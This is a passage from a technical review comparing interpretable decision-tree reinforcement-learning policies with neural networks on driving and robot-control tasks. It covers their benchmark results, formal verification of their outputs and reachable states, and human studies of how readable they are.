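On the Multi-Lane Ring, however, sparsity does seem to save parameters. The sparse tree scored twice as much as the small MLP, which is of similar size. A likely reason is the number of inputs, which is 66 judging by the parameter counts. Every unit in an MLP's first layer needs a weight for every input, while a sparse tree needs no parameters for the inputs it ignores. The small MLP's 221 parameters are enough for only two hidden layers of three units each, and 198 of them are first-layer weights.

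### Two highways and fourteen robots

In Paleja and colleagues' simulation of the I-94 highway, the car enters at the first ramp and has to drive through four-lane traffic to exit at the last one. The reward has six terms, covering speed, time, following distance, route, emergency braking and unsafe lane changes.

The SUMO traffic simulator prevents crashes by braking hard, so Paleja and colleagues counted any deceleration above 10 metres per second squared as a collision and anything between 5 and 10 as a hard brake. They counted a lane change as unsafe if the car tried to merge with too little room ahead or behind, or into a lane that doesn't exist. The returns below are averages over ten episodes, and the lane changes are totals.

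| Policy | Parameters | Return | Unsafe lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT, 2 leaves, one feature | 15 | 878.7 | 14 |
| ICCT, 2 leaves, two features | 23 | 899.7 | 7 |
| ICCT, 4 leaves, one feature | 33 | 858.6 | 30 |
| ICCT, 4 leaves, two features | 49 | 910.9 | 0 |
| ICCT, 8 leaves, one feature | 69 | 871.8 | 9 |
| Small MLP | 46 | 907.1 | 13 |
| Medium MLP | 862 | 901.3 | 0 |
| Large MLP | 71,426 | 897.1 | 3 |

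The large MLP also had one collision and two hard brakes, while the other policies had neither. Paleja and colleagues suggest that this MLP overfitted to its training data and that this shows how brittle large networks are. Three events in ten episodes are weak evidence for a claim about large networks in general.

The best tree and the small MLP are almost the same size, and their returns differ by only 0.4%, so parameter count can't explain why the tree is more readable. An MLP with 19 inputs, one hidden layer of two units and two outputs has exactly 46 parameters. Computing its actions by hand takes 42 multiplications, and each hidden unit mixes all 19 inputs. The tree with 49 parameters takes two comparisons and four multiplications, and a person can see which inputs didn't affect the decision.

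The return is also a poor measure of safety. The small MLP made 13 unsafe lane changes and still got a higher return than the medium MLP, which made none, even though the reward penalises such manoeuvres.

On I-94, at most one of the five trees was a safe controller that followed traffic regulations, although Paleja and colleagues conclude that ICCTs can serve as such controllers. The trees with one feature per leaf made the most unsafe lane changes, perhaps because a steering formula with a single feature can't account for both the car ahead and the car behind.

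Even for the best tree, ten episodes are too few to establish safety. A policy that averaged 0.3 unsafe lane changes per episode, occurring independently, would still have a 5% chance of making none in ten episodes.

The second highway is a stretch of I-280 in California, where the road splits and lanes appear and disappear. Training on the full simulation of 119,347 cars was too slow, so Paleja and colleagues kept only the traffic near the controlled car. They compared six sizes of ICCT with the three MLPs over ten episodes each. The trees with two features per leaf and either two or eight leaves had significantly higher returns than the MLPs. Trees with two features per leaf also did better than those with one.

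This experiment tests whether a small tree can handle a complicated route. The published comparison covers only returns, without the counts of hard brakes and unsafe lane changes given for I-94, so it reveals less about safety. Surprisingly, a tree with two leaves, which has only one test and two linear rules, beat all the networks. Either a nearly linear policy is enough for this route or the networks had not trained well. A purely linear policy would have been a useful baseline.

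The only physical test was on the Robotarium, a robotics research platform that people can use remotely. Fourteen robots drove in a figure of eight, one of them controlled by an ICCT, while a screen showed the tree with the active path highlighted. The test shows that a real vehicle can carry out the tree's commands and that a viewer can follow the tree's decisions live. Paleja and colleagues report no scores for it and did not run a network on the same robots, so it doesn't show which controller works better on hardware.

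### SYMPOL and DTPO against networks

Results for the other directly trained trees are less favourable. Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with an MLP after a million time steps of PPO. Vos and Verwer compared DTPO, limited to 16 leaves, with two neural methods, PPO and a deep Q-network (DQN), the neural form of Q-learning. The table shows the control tasks.

| Tree | Task | Actions | Tree's score | PPO network's score |
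|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | CartPole | discrete | 500 | 500 |
| | Acrobot | discrete | −80 | −72 |
| | LunarLander | discrete | −57 | 241 |
| | MountainCar | continuous | 94 | 95 |
| | Pendulum | continuous | −323 | −191 |
| DTPO | CartPole | discrete | 493.8 | 492.6 |
| | Acrobot | discrete | −85.4 | −79.2 |
| | CartPole swing-up | discrete | 413.6 | 517.1 |
| | Pendulum | two torques | −628.5 | −149.3 |

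Both trees scored about as well as the networks on CartPole and nearly as well on Acrobot. SYMPOL also scored nearly as well on MountainCar. All three tasks have simple solutions. SYMPOL's widest gap was on Lunar Lander, where the MLP scored above the landing threshold and the tree scored far below it.

The leaves explain part of this gap. SYMPOL and DTPO both store constants in their leaves, and ICCT also performed worse with constant leaves. It scored 192.4 on Lunar Lander with them, 106 points below the large MLP, while the three-feature tree was 23 points below. But that score is still about 250 points above SYMPOL's, so there must be other causes.

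One possible explanation is the action space. SYMPOL's lander fires each engine at full power or leaves it off, whereas ICCT's lander can adjust the throttle. A constant leaf in an ICCT can therefore hold a moderate thrust, but a SYMPOL policy has to produce it by switching an engine on and off as the state changes. Distilled trees show a similar difference. Marton and colleagues' distilled tree of depth 8 scored $-150$ with on-off engines, while Paleja and colleagues' DAgger tree with 32 leaves scored 184.7 with adjustable ones. This comparison is only suggestive because the two groups used different teachers and distillation methods.

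The training algorithms also differ, since ICCT uses SAC and SYMPOL uses PPO. A hard tree whose upper tests keep changing may need more than a million steps under PPO, even if an MLP does not. Separating these causes would require training the same tree with both algorithms on both versions of the lander.

The Pendulum results suggest that the two methods have different problems. SYMPOL could apply any torque, but each leaf of its tree outputs a constant, which probably limited its score. Guo and colleagues' ESPL learned a short formula that scored about $-152$, so a readable policy can do well on Pendulum if its output varies smoothly.

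DTPO's training is the likely cause of its poor score. The restriction to full torque can't explain the score, because the DQN scored $-153.8$ with the same two actions. The limit of 16 leaves can't explain it either, because VIPER's tree did much better with the same limit.

On the swing-up task, which needs a larger tree, the 16-leaf limit does account for some of DTPO's gap.

Vos and Verwer tested DTPO on 17 tasks, most of them games and small decision problems rather than control. DTPO scored higher than the better of the two networks on two tasks, the same on one and lower on 14. Vos and Verwer report that a tree from either DTPO or VIPER outperformed both networks on four tasks, but none of those four leads is larger than its standard error, so it is fairer to call them ties.

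Trees did better against networks in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds with discrete moves. In a task where the agent has to avoid lava, SYMPOL scored 0.953 and the MLP 0.760. In a task with a locked door, both scored 0.96. Marton and colleagues conclude that trees suit categorical problems and may not be ideal for physical relationships. Motor control mostly involves physical relationships, which is a reason to use trees with linear leaves, or formulas, for robot policies.

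### Walking robots, arms and cameras

The ICCT, SYMPOL and DTPO tasks have one or two actions at a time, whereas a walking robot has to coordinate many joints. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical current system, a four-legged Unitree B1 robot with an arm on its back and 19 motorised degrees of freedom. Its policy is an MLP with three layers of 128 units and more than 34,000 parameters, trained with PPO in thousands of parallel simulations. The policy sets target positions for the 12 leg joints. A conventional feedback controller then drives each joint towards its target, and a geometric calculation moves the arm.

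With this policy, the real robot walked stably at up to 0.4 metres per second when its arm was at medium height. Its body shook when the arm was raised. When the arm was low, the robot remained stable but walked more slowly and less fluidly. Liu and colleagues did not compare the policy with a readable one, so their work shows how large the task is but not how much performance would be lost by using a readable policy.

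By Paleja and colleagues' method for counting parameters, an ICCT for these legs with 16 leaves, two features per formula and 12 actions would have 1,005 parameters, far fewer than the MLP. But each leaf would contain 12 formulas, so the whole tree would contain 192. To follow one decision, a person would have to go through four tests and evaluate 12 formulas, then work out what the 12 joint movements do together. This estimate does not show whether such a tree could make the legs walk.

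Some of the inputs would also be hard to interpret. Besides joint readings and commands, the MLP receives a vector that a second network estimates while the robot moves, to account for changes in the robot's dynamics. The numbers in this vector have no names or units, so if a tree tested one of them against a threshold, a reader wouldn't know what the test meant.

Simulated walking and running robots with around six motors fall between these two extremes. Ringer and Tokic's distilled trees lost about half of their teachers' scores on them. SMOSE and the HyperCombinator did better on robots of this kind, and SkillTree did well with robot arms. But SMOSE's router is hard to read, and the HyperCombinator and SkillTree both keep a neural component.

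Camera input makes this harder, because a test on a single pixel means little. For this reason, Vos and Verwer chose tasks with informative features and left out image-based ones. A neural object detector can process the camera images before they reach the tree, as Zheng and colleagues did for their formulas. The detector must then be tested too, because the tree could respond correctly to an obstacle that was detected by mistake.

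Results from one simulator may not carry over to another, or to a real robot. When Liu and colleagues ran the same policy in two simulators with the arm held low, the average error in turning speed was 0.231 radians per second in Isaac Gym and 0.123 in MuJoCo. They attribute the difference to how each simulator models contact with the ground. The real robot did not show the persistent oscillations seen in Isaac Gym. Because the choice of simulator can almost double an error, a difference of a few percent between a tree and a network in one simulator is weak evidence for choosing either on a real robot.

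Inspectable controllers for legged robots can also be built without reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues note that controllers that plan by optimisation produce interpretable movements, but need accurate models and a lot of computation. An engineer with a good model of the robot would have to compare a learned tree with this kind of controller as well as with an MLP.

### Seeds, tuning and the choice of inputs

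With few training runs, average scores are uncertain. For five runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors in each direction. On Figure-8, the interval is 1029 to 1149 for the sparse ICCT and 1078 to 1130 for the large MLP. Vos and Verwer used only three seeds, so their intervals extend 4.3 standard errors in each direction. The PPO network's score on the swing-up task has a standard error of 170.7, so its interval extends 734 points in each direction, which is more than the score itself.

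Marton and colleagues evaluated each of their five trained policies in only five episodes, but the difference of almost 300 points on Lunar Lander is too large to be due to chance alone.

Choosing the best version of ICCT for each task after seeing the scores biases the comparison in its favour. The main results include six versions of the tree, which differ in their leaves, and three MLPs. No version of the tree scored highest on every task, so the best scores partly reflect luck, and they overstate the performance an engineer would get by choosing one version in advance. The version with two features per leaf would be a reasonable choice. It was the best sparse tree on three tasks and tied for first on Inverted Pendulum, but it scored 258.4 on Lunar Lander, 13% less than the large MLP.

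A method can lose simply because its settings are wrong, so unequal tuning can distort these comparisons. Marton and colleagues handled this well by running 60 automatic tuning trials each for SYMPOL, the soft tree and the MLP. In the DTPO experiments, the networks used standard settings and trained for 10 million steps, while DTPO trained for 15 million, and its designers had tried a range of learning rates and batch sizes during development. The DQN in those experiments averaged only 306 on CartPole, where Marton and colleagues' MLP reached the maximum of 500. DTPO's lead over that DQN is therefore better evidence that the DQN performed poorly than that trees have an advantage.

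A single change in training can also matter more than most of the differences between trees and MLPs reported here. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GPO*, trained a legged robot with ordinary PPO, which they call a standard choice for such robots, and with a version that restricts the motor torques at first and gradually widens their range. They kept the policy architecture and the reward the same. They then tested both policies on a real Unitree Go2, with ten trials of each test:

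| Test | Ordinary PPO | PPO with growing torque range |
|---|---|---|
| Push from the side | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Muddy or slippery slopes | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Force from above | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

A comparison with the ordinary PPO policy alone could have made a readable policy look far better merely because the network's training had gone badly. A tree's training could also go badly, since most training methods were designed for networks, so a tree's low score may reflect its training rather than the best a tree of that size can do.

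Well-chosen input features probably help trees more than networks, although both received the same inputs in these experiments. The I-94 policies receive the distance and speed of the nearest cars ahead and behind in each lane, so a tree can test a gap directly. If they received only the positions of all the cars, a tree couldn't check a gap with a single test, because each test uses only one feature, whereas an MLP could learn to subtract the positions in its first layer.

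Training both kinds of policy twice, once with raw positions and once with gaps, would measure this effect. If the tree did well only with gaps, its score would be partly due to the engineer's choice of input.

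## What can be proved about a readable policy

Test scores cover only the states that a policy reaches during testing. An engineer approving a car's controller also needs to know what it could do in every other state. Paleja and colleagues ask what range of outputs a policy can produce for a given range of inputs. In their example, an engineer wants to be sure that a car never accelerates by more than 5 metres per second squared when a person is within 5 metres. A stricter rule would forbid any acceleration at that distance. For a decision tree, a short calculation shows whether such a rule holds in every state.

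### Four boxes and their corners

Suppose the car's four-leaf tree keeps its earlier tests, first on the gap and then on speed, but has a linear rule in each leaf. The gap $g$ is now the distance to the vehicle or person ahead and runs from 0 to 100 metres. The speed $v$ runs from 0 to 30 metres per second.

Each test splits a box in two along one variable. At the root, the box contains every state. The short-gap branch's box contains gaps from 0 to 25 metres and all speeds, and the branch's speed test splits it at a speed of 15. The tree ends up with four boxes, and every state falls into exactly one.

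| Leaf | Gap | Speed | Rule for the acceleration | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long gap, fast | 25 to 100 | 25 to 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long gap, slow | 25 to 100 | 0 to 25 | $0.1(25-v)$ | 0 | 2.5 |
| Short gap, fast | 0 to 25 | 15 to 30 | $0.1(g-2v)$ | −6 | −0.5 |
| Short gap, slow | 0 to 25 | 0 to 15 | $0.1(g-2v)+0.5$ | −2.5 | 3 |

A linear rule takes its highest and lowest values at corners of the box. A box with $d$ features has $2^d$ corners, but there is no need to try them all, because each feature contributes separately. If feature $j$ has slope $\kappa_j$ and runs from $l_j$ to $r_j$, and the rule's offset is $\phi$, the highest output is

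$$\phi+\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max(\kappa_jl_j,\ \kappa_jr_j).$$

To check the rule about people, the engineer keeps only the part of each box where the gap is at most 5 metres, which eliminates the two long-gap boxes. In the fast short-gap leaf, the highest output is now $0.1(5-30)=-2.5$, so the car always brakes. In the slow short-gap leaf, the highest output is $0.1\times5+0.5=1$, which breaks the rule. The corner where this occurs gives a counterexample in which a stationary car pulls away with a person 5 metres in front of it, a situation that a long series of test drives might never include.

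The engineer can repair the leaf by changing its offset from $0.5$ to $-0.5$, which makes the rule $0.1(g-5-2v)$. The target gap is then 5 metres plus the distance travelled in two seconds. Within 5 metres, the rule's highest output is zero, so the repaired tree never outputs a positive acceleration there at any speed in the range.

A rule such as "never accelerate when the gap is under two seconds" takes a little more work, because the boundary of the region it covers, $g<2v$, cuts diagonally through the boxes. The engineer then has to solve a small linear program for each leaf.

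### The smallest change that breaks a rule

Sensors make errors, so the engineer may also ask how wrong a reading has to be before the car does something forbidden. In the earlier version of the tree, with constant leaves of 0, $+1$, $-3$ and $-1$, a car travelling at 28 metres per second with a gap of 10 metres brakes at $-3$. The only leaf that accelerates is the one for long gaps and speeds up to 25. To reach it, the measured gap has to rise by 15 metres and the measured speed also has to fall by 3 metres per second. The car therefore will not accelerate as long as neither reading is off by more than 15.

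For each offending leaf, then, one takes the largest distance over the features, and the answer is the smallest of these over the leaves:

$$r^*=\min_{i\ \text{offending}}\ \max_{t}\ \epsilon_{i,t}.$$

Here $\epsilon_{i,t}$ is the distance from the current value of feature $t$ to leaf $i$'s interval, or zero if the value is inside it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues derived this formula for classification trees in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019).

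Paleja and colleagues adapt it to ICCTs, but their Equation 13 takes a minimum over the features where Chen and colleagues take a maximum. In the example, the printed formula gives 3, but with errors of 3 the car would measure a gap of 13 and a speed of 25, and it would still brake. The printed formula usually gives zero, because it does so whenever at least one feature already lies inside the offending leaf's interval. Their eight-leaf Lunar Lander tree tests at most three of the eight features on any path, so the result would be zero in every state. The formula also contradicts their definition of the smallest change, so it is probably a slip. Correcting it would not affect the running time, since a maximum takes no longer to compute than a minimum.

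A distance that combines metres with metres per second depends on the units. It makes sense to divide each feature by its sensor's typical error first, so that $r^*$ is the number of typical errors the policy can tolerate.

With linear leaves, the output can become forbidden without the state leaving its leaf. In the unrepaired tree, a car at 10 metres per second with a gap of 5 metres brakes at $-1$. If the measured gap is too long by $r$ and the measured speed too low by $r$, the command is $-1+0.3r$, so the car accelerates once $r$ exceeds about 3.3. For any fixed $r$, the possible readings form a box around the true state. The overlap between this box and a leaf's box is also a box, and the corner formula gives the highest output there. Searching over $r$ then finds the smallest error that breaks the rule. Paleja and colleagues apply their running-time result to linear leaves on the grounds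 that the corner calculation takes little computation. Their argument covers a fixed range of inputs, but finding the smallest change also requires the search over $r$.

The check is fast because each node's box is a copy of its parent's with one interval changed. Copying $d$ intervals for each of $n$ nodes takes time proportional to $nd$, or $O(nd)$, and the work in the leaves takes about as long. For an ICCT with 16 leaves and the 66 inputs of the Multi-Lane Ring, this means copying about 2,000 intervals. For constant leaves, Chen and colleagues reduce the time to $O(n)$ by calculating the distances on the way down. A new test can only increase the distance on the one feature it uses, so the algorithm has to store only the largest distance so far.

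This speed depends on having a single tree. In an ensemble of $K$ trees with $n$ leaves each, a state lands in one leaf of every tree, so a verifier may have to check up to $n^K$ combinations. Chen and colleagues note that the general problem for ensembles is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size.

### Neural networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking even simple properties of a neural network with ReLU units is also NP-complete. If we fix which units pass their input on and which output zero, the network is a linear rule and easy to check, but $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ combinations. A policy with two hidden layers of 64 units each has up to $2^{128}$ combinations, or about $3\times10^{38}$.

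NP-completeness describes the worst case, although Paleja and colleagues write that verifying a network is NP-complete "in the best case". A particular network may still be easy to check, because many combinations of active and inactive units never occur for the inputs in question. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, takes advantage of this by splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary. They applied it to 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Among other things, they proved that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course.

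Bastani and colleagues compared the two kinds of policy on Pong by measuring how far the inputs could change from each of five random states before the action changed. For VIPER's tree of 769 nodes, this took just under 2.9 seconds per state. For a neural policy, Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Larger trees also took longer to check, with the DAgger tree of 7,967 nodes taking 36 to 40 seconds. Kohler and colleagues object that such comparisons are hard to interpret, because researchers check trees and networks with very different software. Better software could have made checking the tree faster too, since Bastani and colleagues solved a linear program for every leaf, although the box formula needs only a few comparisons.

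Reluplex is also no longer a good measure of what is possible. Verification tools now compete every year on the same set of networks. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 benchmarks range from the aircraft networks to large image classifiers. That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates linear upper and lower bounds for each layer on a graphics processor and, when the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases. It supports convolutional networks and transformers. Even so, Ladner and colleagues call neural network verification an open problem.

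A policy with 128 ReLU units is less than half the size of the networks that Katz and colleagues checked in 2017, so an engineer today can probably bound its outputs too, at least over a modest range of inputs. But with a single tree, the engineer knows in advance that the check will finish quickly and give an exact answer. If the tree is small, someone else can repeat the check by hand.

### When a bounded output is not enough

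The repaired tree never accelerates within 5 metres of a person, but the car it controls can still hit one. Suppose the car is moving at 20 metres per second when it is 25 metres from a person standing still ahead. At speeds up to 20, the strongest braking in either short-gap leaf is 4 metres per second squared. Over 25 metres, this can reduce the square of the speed by at most $2\times4\times25=200$, from 400 to 200. The car therefore hits the person at 14 metres per second or more, even though it obeys the rule by braking throughout the last 5 metres.

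The rule also depends on the measured gap rather than the actual one, so if the detector misses the person and reports 100 metres of free road, the tree may accelerate without breaking the rule.

To prove that the car avoids a collision, the engineer has to analyse the policy and the physics together, which is called closed-loop verification. Let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows state $s$ after action $a$, and let $\mathcal{S}_0$ contain every permitted starting state. The states that the system can reach one step later are

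$$\mathcal{S}_{i+1}=\{f(s,\pi(s)) : s\in\mathcal{S}_i\}.$$

If none of the sets up to $\mathcal{S}_n$ contains a collision, the car is safe for $n$ steps. Unlike the check on outputs, this proof requires a model of the physics.

*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes two ways to check whether a controller can break a rule over several steps. The first writes all the steps as a single logical formula and uses a solver to search for a trajectory that breaks the rule. The second calculates the reachable states a few steps at a time. This is often more tractable, but it can greatly overestimate the set of reachable states because errors carry over from one step to the next.

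The car shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the gap and the speed are each uncertain by a range of 2, the obstacle stands still, and the rule $0.1(g-2v)$ applies throughout. The acceleration then has a range of 0.6. After a tenth of a second, a program that adds the ranges gets a speed range of 2.06. The true range has shrunk to 1.98 because faster cars brake harder, a connection the program ignores. After 100 steps, the program's speed range is more than 100 metres per second wide, while the true one is below 1.

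### VIPER's proofs

Bastani and colleagues used the single-formula approach for a simplified version of Pong, in which a ball bounces off three walls without friction and a paddle has to catch it at the bottom. VIPER's tree had 31 nodes and had played 50 games without a mistake. To prove that it never loses, they assumed a minimum vertical speed for the ball and showed that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument applies again from the moment of return, so a proof over 40 steps covers a game of any length.

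The first attempt failed because the solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. The neural teacher did not make this mistake, so it probably came from the distillation. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix it either by adding a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in those states or by lengthening the paddle from 8 to 9 units. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

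Their second proof concerns a cart that moves right while keeping a pole upright. It replaces the equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is accurate while the pole is nearly vertical, and covers only ten steps, or a fifth of a second at the usual time step for this task. The solver took 1.5 seconds.

The third proof concerns stability, which means that the cart and pole return to rest in the upright position after a small disturbance. An earlier tree and its neural teacher both earned a perfect reward without being stable, because the task only requires the pole not to fall. Bastani and colleagues therefore used the two-leaf tree with linear rules that they had copied from a classical controller. For the leaf that contains the upright position, they looked for a Lyapunov function $V(s)=s^{\top}Ps$, with a fixed matrix $P$, that is zero in that position, positive everywhere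 else nearby, and always decreasing as the system moves. The proof uses a polynomial approximation of the physics and covers all states in which each of the four variables is within 0.03 of its target, which is 1.7 degrees for the pole's angle.

One step of the general method has a gap. Bastani and colleagues take the region where $V$ guarantees stability under that leaf's rule and keep the part inside the leaf's box. But a state in that part could cross into another leaf's box, where a different rule applies, before it settles. The safe choice is the largest region of the form $V(s)\le\rho$ that fits inside the box. Whether this would change the published result depends on where the tree's threshold lies.

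### Longer proofs, step by step

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) calculates the reachable states one step at a time. It starts with a box of states and cuts it along the tree's thresholds, so that each piece has a single action. It then moves each piece forward using the equations of motion and encloses the result in a new box. The new boxes can be slightly too large, so a failed check may be a false alarm, but a successful check is a proof. The program also rounds every bound outwards to allow for the computer's limited precision.

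They applied this method to 21 trees distilled with VIPER for CartPole, where the pole must stay up and the cart must stay on the track. None passed verification for the full 200 steps, and in simulation 20 of them failed from at least one of 100 million sampled starting states. One tree with a nearly perfect average score failed from only 12 of those states. A thousand test episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a state. A ten-step proof would also have missed the problem, because this tree passed verification over ten steps.

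Longer proofs take more computation because each box can be cut again at every step, and a larger tree cuts it more often. König and colleagues trained SYMPOL trees for CartPole and could prove them safe for 64 steps on average. Their method, VESPA, then trains the trees further. It traces each box that breaks the rule back ten steps and starts half of the new training episodes there. This raised the average to at least 92.7 steps, or just under two seconds, compared with at least 85.2 after further training from ordinary starting states. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs and proved no tree safe for all 200 steps. The average score also fell from 496 to 423.

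The results were better on a mountain car task with continuous actions, which has only two state variables. "Safe" means that the car reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps, and none of the original trees could do this from every starting position. After VESPA's training, König and colleagues obtained a complete proof in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 when the extra training used ordinary starting states. The 60 runs began from only six distinct trees. The proofs replace boxes with zonotopes, symmetric shapes with slanted sides that can represent how position and velocity depend on each other.

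All these step-by-step proofs check the system only at the moments when the policy acts. A car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres between two decisions, so it could pass through a forbidden state unnoticed. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues addressed this problem in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (2023). According to König and colleagues, the method also passes sets of reachable states through the tree, but follows the motion in continuous time. König and colleagues report that, on the mountain car task, the earlier proofs by Schilling's group for trees and by Huang and colleagues (2022) for neural controllers cover only 15% to 30% of the starting positions that VESPA covers.

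A proof of this kind holds for a real system only if its model covers how that system behaves. For CartPole and the mountain car, the equations of motion are known because they define the simulator. A real machine also has friction, delays and sensor errors, and the engineer would have to enlarge the reachable set at every step to allow for them. For a car following another, the set would also have to include everything the driver ahead might do. If that driver may brake harder than the following car can, no policy can be proved safe from a short gap at high speed.

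## Whether people can read and use these policies

A solver can check only the rules that somebody wrote down. A person who reads the policy might also notice a fault that no rule covers, provided that people can follow such policies. Researchers often assume that they can. Ringer and Tokic, for example, write that human studies have consistently found decision trees more interpretable than neural policies, but the two works they cite are a position paper on classifiers and Lipton's essay, which contains no experiment. Paleja and colleagues and Silva and colleagues tested the assumption on people.

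### Working out an action by hand

Paleja and colleagues ran an online survey with 34 participants, whose average age was 25. Each question showed a driving policy and a set of inputs, and the participant had to calculate what the policy would do. Everyone worked with an ICCT drawn as a tree, an ICCT written out as text, and an MLP. The text version has a short paragraph for each leaf, listing the tests on the path to that leaf and giving the leaf's formula. Paleja and colleagues thought this version might help people who had never seen a tree diagram.

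Participants did three calculations with each policy. Every calculation had two outputs, acceleration and lane change, so the highest possible score was six. Some participants received policies for the I-94 highway and others for the Multi-Lane Ring, and some also saw a picture of the traffic.

On I-94, people calculated more outputs correctly with the tree than with the MLP ($p<0.05$). They took less time with either the tree or the text than with the MLP, and rated both as more interpretable on a 13-item questionnaire ($p<0.001$ for time and for ratings). Results were similar on the Multi-Lane Ring. The tree and the text did not differ significantly on any of the three measures.

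Two of Paleja and colleagues' predictions failed. They expected practice to help more with the tree than with the MLP, but people were fastest and most accurate on their first attempt. Participants may have grown tired. The first questions may also have been easier, because they came from the start of a drive, when there are fewer cars. Giving each participant the questions in a different order would have separated these explanations.

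The picture of the traffic did not help either. Scores and ratings were slightly lower with it for all three policies, and people were faster only with the MLP. This is weak evidence that context makes no difference, because each person saw the picture either throughout or not at all. If the groups were equal, about 17 people worked on I-94, and eight or nine of them had the picture.

The tree's advantage in time is about what one would expect from the amount of arithmetic, since even the smallest I-94 network needs about ten times as many multiplications per decision as the best tree. People gave their ratings just after doing these calculations, so the ratings may mostly reflect how much effort the calculations took.

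Silva and colleagues had run a smaller study with 15 people and policies for balancing a pole on a cart. Each participant used a hardened tree, a hardened rule list and a network to work out the policy's action in five states. A rule list is a tree in which one branch of every test leads directly to an action, so a person reads down the list until a test succeeds.

To spare people the full calculation, Silva and colleagues removed the network's activation functions and replaced its weights with binary values, so the network in this study was not one that had balanced a pole. People still took longer with it than with the tree or the list, and they rated it lower ($p<0.0001$ in every comparison). The Friedman statistic, which measures how far people's rankings agree, was 26 for the times, out of a maximum of 30 for 15 people and three policies, so the pattern was much the same for almost everyone.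 When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have abandoned the task if given it.

The analysis covers ratings and times but not how often the answers were right. Its test statistics suggest that people were quickest with the rule list but liked the tree best. The tree was also the better controller after hardening, with a nearly perfect score, while the rule list averaged 414 points out of 500.

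### From calculating to judging

Both studies measure simulatability over a single time step. That is a fair test of the definition, but an engineer rarely needs to know only what a car will do in one state. Engineers more often need to know why the car braked late or whether it should be on the road, and a person can get every calculation right without being able to answer either question.

*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) comes a little closer to testing whether people can predict what a policy will do. Participants saw a driving robot's camera image and short logical rules extracted from the neurons of its neural policy, then guessed which of two steering angles the robot would choose next. People who found the rules helpful also tended to guess correctly. The paper describes the experiment as minimal and calls for more rigorous ones. The rules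 also explain a neural policy after training, so the result provides little evidence about policies that people can read directly.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) ran a much larger experiment on whether people can approve or reject a robot's instructions. They studied signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about time, such as "always stay out of this area" or "reach that square within ten steps". Researchers often call specifications in this notation interpretable. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers making this claim about temporal logic, and none had tested it on people other than the authors.

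The 62 participants judged whether specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid were valid. A specification was valid if at least one plan could satisfy it and every plan that did was sure to win the game. Participants first learned the rules and notation and answered practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases and earned more money for correct answers.

On average, the participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored 15 on average. The participants leaned towards that answer, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

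Each specification appeared as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Neither the format nor the specification's length or depth made a significant difference. Familiarity with formal methods correlated with higher scores, but only at 0.28.

These results don't transfer directly to policies. A specification allows many plans, and the reader has to imagine the worst of them, whereas a tree policy gives one action for each state. But someone approving a controller has a similar difficulty, because they have to work out what a set of sensible rules will lead to. The car in the earlier example obeyed its rule to brake when a person was within 5 metres and still hit the person, yet a reader who checked each leaf would have found nothing wrong.

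People with training seem to show the same gap. Siu and colleagues cite a study in which students on a specification course correctly interpreted 89% of the symbols in another formal language, but only 63% of its incomplete operations. Knowing what each part means, which Lipton's decomposability requires, is apparently much easier than knowing what the parts imply together.

### Measuring readability without people

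User studies are slow and expensive, and their results hold for particular users and tasks. Kohler and colleagues therefore propose to compare policies by computer. In a step they call unfolding, they rewrite every policy as a plain Python program that does one operation at a time, as a person would have to, without matrix operations or library calls. They use the program's running time for one decision as a proxy for the effort of working out an action, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

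A linear policy for the mountain car task, for example, turns into three scores computed from the car's position $p$ and velocity $v$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{push left:}\quad & 0.969p-30.83v+0.575\\
\text{no push:}\quad & -0.205p+22.592v-0.63\\
\text{push right:}\quad & -0.763p+8.237v+0.054
\end{aligned}$$

The program picks the action with the highest score. With the car near the bottom of the valley ($p=-0.5$) and moving right at $v=0.02$, the scores are $-0.53$, $-0.08$ and $0.60$, so it pushes right. At $v=-0.02$ they are $0.71$, $-0.98$ and $0.27$, so it pushes left.

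Unfolding was necessary because, without it, policies of the same type took about the same time and space regardless of how many parameters they had. That contradicts earlier findings that a tree's size affects how interpretable people find it. After unfolding, trees ran faster than MLPs, but an MLP could have a smaller program than a tree with a similar number of parameters. This matches Lipton's distinction between using a model once and reading all of it. No type of policy was best on both speed and program size.

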